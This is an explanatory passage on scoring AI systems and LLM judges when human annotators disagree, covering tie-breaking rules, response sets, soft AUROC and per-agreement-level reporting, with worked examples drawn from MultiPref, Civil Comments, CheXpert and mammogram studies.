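Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, each with three possible answers and votes from three annotators. The annotators are unanimous on 800 items and split 1-1-1 on the other 200. An AI system gives the unanimous answer on 95% of the 800 items. On the split items, any answer it gives matches one vote in three. Its score depends on how the developer treats the splits:

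| Treatment of the split items | Score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 760/800 = 95% | 100% |
| Compare the system with a randomly chosen annotator | (760 + 66.7)/1,000 = 82.7% | 86.7% |
| Accept any answer that got a vote | 960/1,000 = 96% | 100% |
| Choose one of the three answers as the gold label by a fixed rule | Between 76% and 96% | 100% |

The system is right on 95% of the items where people agree on the answer. Across the whole test, a random member of the panel would agree with the system 82.7% of the time, only 4 points below the 86.7% maximum that any system could reach. Both figures are correct, but a developer who reports 95% without mentioning the 200 excluded items makes the system look better than it is on the full test.

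The same data can also make the system look better than people. Scoring each annotator against the other two gives 80%, because they match on all the unanimous items and on none of the splits. The system gets 82.7%, although it made 40 mistakes on the unanimous items. The comparison is unfair because an item counts as a split only when the annotators themselves disagree. A fair human benchmark must use people from outside the panel.

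A second system that is right on 90% of the unanimous items would trail by 5 points if the developer excludes the splits, and by 4 points if the developer measures agreement with a random annotator. Both methods rank the systems in the same order because every system matches exactly one vote on each split item. Drawing one vote per split item as the gold label adds noise, however. If the two systems answer independently, their expected difference falls from 3.8 standard errors without the splits to 2.8 with them. Adding 200 arbitrary labels weakens the comparison about as much as losing 360 of the unanimous items.

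### Tie-breaking rules and rankings

Jha found that tie-breaking rules decide about half of the expert labels in MultiPref. To test whether the rules also affect rankings, Jha ranked the dataset's six models by win rate under each of five rules, once with expert labels and once with crowd labels. One of the five rules excludes pairs rather than breaking ties, keeping only the 2,885 of 10,461 on which the two experts agree with each other and the two crowdworkers do too.

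| Rule when two experts or two crowdworkers disagree | Expert and crowd labels differ | They name opposite winners | Kendall's tau between the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the pair | 23.6% | 9.2% | 1 |
| Record a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 1 |
| A over B over tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1 |
| B over tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 1 |
| A over tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 0.467 |

Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six models form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.467 means that 11 pairs kept their order and 4 reversed it. Jha attributes this result to the dataset having 1.78 times as many labels for B as for A.

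The pairs left after exclusion still include items with no majority. On about 265 of the 2,885 pairs, both experts chose one option and both crowdworkers chose the other, splitting the four votes 2-2. On about 415 more, one group chose a winner and the other called a tie. A project that had hired only experts, or only crowdworkers, would have recorded each of these pairs as unanimous.

Jha found a similar pattern on MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots. On 246 items that needed no tie-breaking rule, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% and picked opposite winners on 8.5%, but the ranking of six models stayed the same. Neither comparison shows that the kind of annotator caused the differences. Two experts on MultiPref disagree half the time, so two other experts might also have produced many different labels. This cannot be checked because MultiPref has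 only two experts per item.

The rankings stayed the same because most differences between expert and crowd labels cancel out over thousands of pairs. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, while the gaps between neighbouring models ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points. But when Jha repeatedly resampled the pairs at random, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples.

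Jha then estimated what would happen on larger leaderboards, assuming that

- the shift in each model's win rate is independent of the others and roughly normally distributed,
- the difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, as in the MultiPref data,
- the models are evenly spaced over the same range of about 20 points.

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes place |
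|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

With ten models, for example, each neighbouring pair has about a 20% chance of swapping, and there are nine such pairs.

The 28% in the table probably matches the 28% from resampling by coincidence, although Jha takes the match as support for the method. The table assumes equal gaps of 4 points, but the real gaps are uneven, and using them in the same calculation gives about 60%. The size of the shifts is also uncertain because it is estimated from only six models. If the true standard deviation were 40% smaller, the chance that some models change places would fall to about 50% for ten models but stay at about 99% for twenty. Some models on a large leaderboard would therefore very likely change places if the annotators were different, although many of these swaps would be between models about a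 point apart.

An LLM judge's agreement with people also depends on which people supplied the labels. Jha tested three judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more often with the crowd labels than with the expert labels. The gaps were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points when each judge was scored only on items where it gave the same verdict in both presentation orders. On all items, the gaps were between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three were compatible with zero. Some of the difference may come from the tie-breaking rule rather than the experts' opinions. Swapping the order of the responses had a larger effect, reversing the judges' preference on 24% to 45% of items.

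### Letting raters accept several answers

Tie-breaking rules apply after annotators have voted, but some splits arise only because annotators have to pick one of several answers they accept, as with the Malaysian prompts. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking raters for a response set of every answer they consider reasonable. According to an earlier abstract, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, a question may have several correct answers either because the instructions lack the context needed to interpret a statement or because they use a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype".

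Suppose raters judge whether a comment is toxic. If t is the share who accept only "toxic", b the share who accept both answers, and f the share of this second group who choose "toxic" when they have to pick one, then

P(chooses "toxic") = t + f × b

People and LLM judges may make the choice differently. The table compares people with two hypothetical judges that each rate the comment many times.

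| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Choose "toxic" when they accept both | Forced choice: "toxic" | Response set includes "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 75% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge B | 40% | 60% | 0% | – | 40% | 40% |

A developer who compares forced choices will prefer judge B, because its choices match people's exactly. Judge A matches people on which labels are acceptable but tends to pick the other label when it has to choose one. If a website hides comments that at least half of its users would accept as toxic, judge A would correctly hide this one, while judge B would leave it up.

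More votes of the same kind do not solve the problem, because many combinations of t, b and f give the same 40%. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, proves that forced choices reveal the response sets only if there is an option for each possible set. A yes/no question therefore needs a third option, such as "maybe", for people who find both answers reasonable.

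Response sets also distinguish two kinds of 2-2 split. If all four raters find both answers reasonable, each answer has 100% acceptance. If two accept only "toxic" and two accept only "not toxic", each has 50%. Guerdan and colleagues compare the raters' acceptance rates with the judge's using the mean squared difference, which in the example is 0 for judge A and (0.3² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.05 for judge B.

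They tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. In the worst case, judges chosen through validation with forced choices performed 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In one example on Guerdan's code page for the project, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choices.

The earlier version shows how much such results can depend on assumptions. It uses Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with forced-choice votes on toxicity. Because these votes record only one answer per rater, the researchers had to assume how often raters would also have accepted an answer they did not choose, which they represent by a parameter β. For two of the five judges, the table gives the share of comments on which each judge made the same filtering decision as people.

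| Judge | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 66% | 68% | 55% | 42% |
| Mistral Small | 6% | 26% | 52% | 84% | 100% |

Agreement with the majority label always selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because β does not affect forced choices. Claude was the best judge up to β = 0.2, but at β = 0.3 it did about a third worse than Mistral Small. The figures suggest that Mistral Small called nearly every comment toxic and won at high β because nearly every comment then counted as toxic. The response-set measure made the opposite error at β = 0, selecting Mistral Small, which agreed with people on only 6% of comments.

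Developers should therefore measure β rather than guess it. According to the code page, about 100 ratings collected in both formats are enough to estimate the response sets reasonably well. Response sets may save time on simple questions, since raters no longer have to settle on a single answer, but could take longer on questions with many options.

In simulations, careless mistakes by raters usually affected which judge came out best less than forced choices did, even with an error rate of 30%. Mistakes affect the human ratings that all judges are compared with, whereas forced choices also distort each judge's own answers. The number of ratings also mattered, but one rating per item on a question that covered every response set led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings on a question that did not.

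### Scoring against vote shares

A project that has only ordinary votes can still score a system without turning them into gold labels. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, recommend soft versions of AUROC and average precision, two common measures for yes/no questions. AUROC is the AUC used in earlier examples. Average precision is high when most of the items a system ranks near the top are positive.

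Let p be the share of annotators who answered "yes" on an item, n₊ the sum of p over all items, and n₋ the sum of 1 − p. Then

soft AUROC = Σ p_j (1 − p_i) / (n₊ × n₋)

where the sum runs over all pairs in which the system ranks item j above item i. The other measure is

soft average precision = Σ p_i × P_i / n₊

where P_i is the average vote share of the items from the top of the ranking down to item i. With unanimous votes, both formulas give the ordinary measures.

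Suppose four radiologists look for a disease on four scans. They vote 4-0 for disease on scan W, 3-1 on X, 2-2 on Y and 0-4 on Z, so n₊ is 2.25 and n₋ is 1.75. One system ranks the scans W, X, Y, Z, and the other ranks them W, Y, X, Z. For the first ranking, the soft AUROC is

(1 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) / (2.25 × 1.75) = 0.857

| Ranking | AUROC without scan Y | Soft AUROC | Average precision without scan Y | Soft average precision |
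|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, X, Y, Z | 1 | 0.857 | 1 | 0.903 |
| W, Y, X, Z | 1 | 0.794 | 1 | 0.861 |

If the developer excludes the split scan, the systems look equally good. The soft measures give a higher score to the system that ranks the 3-1 scan above the 2-2 scan. No ranking can score above 0.857 here, so a soft score needs to be compared with its maximum. Lionetti and colleagues also give a version of the formula that counts an item's own "yes" and "no" votes as correctly ordered. This version adds 0.11 to both soft AUROC scores in the example, so the same system stays ahead.

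The researchers tested four standard image-recognition networks on 13 medical imaging tasks. Replacing AUROC with its soft version changed which network scored best on four tasks, and doing the same for average precision changed it on five. The table gives the AUROC for two tasks on which the best network changed, one from CheXpert and one from VinDr, another collection of chest X-rays.

| Network | VinDr, collapsed lung: ordinary | VinDr, collapsed lung: soft | CheXpert, enlarged heart: ordinary | CheXpert, enlarged heart: soft |
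|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b0 | 0.958 | 0.903 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.877 | 0.866 | 0.732 | 0.678 |
| VGG-16 | 0.928 | 0.924 | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| ViT-base | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.632 | 0.616 |

These changes are only indirect evidence about no-majority items. VinDr has three votes per image on a yes/no question, so every image has a majority. Its change comes from treating 2-1 votes differently from 3-0 votes. CheXpert has eight votes per test image, which allows 4-4 splits, but the researchers do not report separate results for images with tied votes.

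Many of the differences are also small. On a leaderboard of ten existing models for CheXpert, the model with the best AUROC for an enlarged heart fell to sixth under the soft measure, but its soft score was only 0.004 below the new leader's.

Lionetti and colleagues also randomly resampled the votes on each image 1,000 times to check how much the rankings depend on chance variation in the votes. Soft average precision gave significantly more stable rankings than the ordinary version on eight of nine tasks, and soft AUROC did so on three of nine. This makes sense because one changed vote can reverse a majority label but moves the vote share of an image with eight votes by only 12.5 percentage points. More stable rankings are not necessarily more accurate, though. If most doctors overlook a faint lesion, a system scores better on a soft measure by ranking that image low.

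### Separate scores for each level of agreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that contested items can hide the difference between an expert and a poor system. They assume that if a share p of experts gives the majority answer, a new expert will give it with probability p, so the expert's expected accuracy is also p. If experts are divided 60-40 on each item, an expert has about a 0.002% chance of matching the majority on at least 80 of 100 items, compared with 99% if 90% of experts agree. On a yes/no question that divides experts evenly, an expert does no better than random guessing.

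The researchers tested this on 500 CheXpert X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the majority labels, and three others served as the human benchmark, so no radiologist was unfairly compared with a panel that included them. The table compares these three with Google's Gemini 3 on two of the nine findings. "Support devices" are objects such as tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | Votes of the five radiologists | X-rays | X-rays with the finding | F1: radiologists | F1: Gemini 3 | Accuracy: radiologists | Accuracy: Gemini 3 |
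|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3-2 | 142 | 72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 66% | 63% |
| Enlarged heart | 4-1 | 196 | 73 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 79% | 72% |
| Enlarged heart | 5-0 | 162 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 98% | 91% |
| Enlarged heart | All | 500 | 151 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 81% | 75% |
| Support devices | 3-2 | 50 | 29 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
| Support devices | 4-1 | 105 | 74 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 90% | 77% |
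| Support devices | 5-0 | 345 | 158 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
| Support devices | All | 500 | 261 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% |

Gemini's F1 for an enlarged heart is 0.02 below the radiologists' on all X-rays but 0.35 below on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues present this as an example of a misleading overall score, but the 0.35 gap is weak evidence because only six of the unanimous X-rays show an enlarged heart. F1 also falls when positive cases are rare. By their formula, an expert who matches the majority 90% of the time has an expected F1 of 0.90 if half of the cases are positive, but 0.15 if 1% are. The accuracy gap is 7 points on both the X-rays with 4-1 votes and those with 5-0 votes, and 6 points overall, so the overall accuracy gap is not very misleading.

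Support devices are a better example, because the contested X-rays do make the system look close to the radiologists. The gap in accuracy between the system and the radiologists is 5 points on 3-2 votes and 26 points on 345 unanimous X-rays, of which 158 show a device.

The same problem can affect comparisons between AI systems. The older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the 3-2 X-rays, but Gemini 3 was ahead on the unanimous ones. All the 3-2 X-rays have a majority, so the experiment again does not test full splits, which should distinguish systems even less under the coin-toss model.

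The researchers also reanalysed about 200,000 mammograms that had each been read by two doctors, with a further consensus label if the two disagreed. They had no independent doctor to compare with the AI system, so they simulated one by drawing from the same labels. The simulated doctor is always right on unanimous mammograms because every label it can draw is the same, so the large gap between it and the AI system on those mammograms is weak evidence about real doctors.

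When even experts score low, Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of annotator agreement, along with the number of items and the share of positive cases at each level. For yes/no questions, they advise against judging a system by its overall score alone if that score is below 80%.

Some researchers doubt that soft labels solve the problem of testing on items with no majority, because an expert who gives a single answer on an evenly divided item can still match the label only by chance. This argument is less convincing when a system reports probabilities. On a 50-50 item, a system that predicts 50% predicts the votes better than one that predicts 99%. A system that always predicts 50% would do well on those items but badly on unanimous ones, so the test needs both kinds.

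### Choosing items by purpose

Agreed items are better for comparing two systems' skill at questions with a right answer, because their labels are more reliable and arbitrary labels on the rest would only add noise. The agreed labels can still be wrong, as when most specialists miss a faint lesion. Agreed items, like the unanimous tweets in the study of offensive language, also tend to be easier than the items a system will handle in use.

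To predict how often users will agree with a system, a developer needs to test it on all the items, in the proportions users will supply them. Separate scores for each level of agreement let others recalculate the result for different mixes of items. If 40% of the items in the opening example were splits instead of 20%, expected agreement with a random annotator would be 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 33.3% = 70.3%, and the ceiling would be 73.3%. Readers can do this only if the developer reports how many items fall into each group, as a 3×2 table does for unclear medical results.

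Keeping contested items matters most for LLM judges that will compare chatbots. Suppose annotators split 2-2 on 20% of pairs, and a judge always picks the longer response on those pairs. Testing the judge only on pairs where annotators agree would not reveal this bias. A chatbot that always writes the longer response would win all of the contested pairs instead of half, raising its overall win rate by 10 percentage points. A real example of such a bias is the LLM judge's preference for compliance over refusal on WildBench's divisive prompts. Benchmark creators can remove such prompts if they want to compare general ability, but if they want to know how a chatbot handles borderline requests, they should keep the prompts and replace the judge's verdict with human vote shares.

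Tests of content filters also need contested items, but someone has to decide how much disagreement is enough to act on. Guerdan and colleagues use response sets to set an explicit threshold for the share of raters who must find "toxic" a reasonable answer before a comment counts as toxic. A service for children might choose 20%, and a forum for political debate 60%. A comment that 40% of raters accept as toxic should be hidden on the children's service and left up on the forum. A test of only unanimously rated comments would give the same result for both thresholds, so it could not show whether a filter suits either site.
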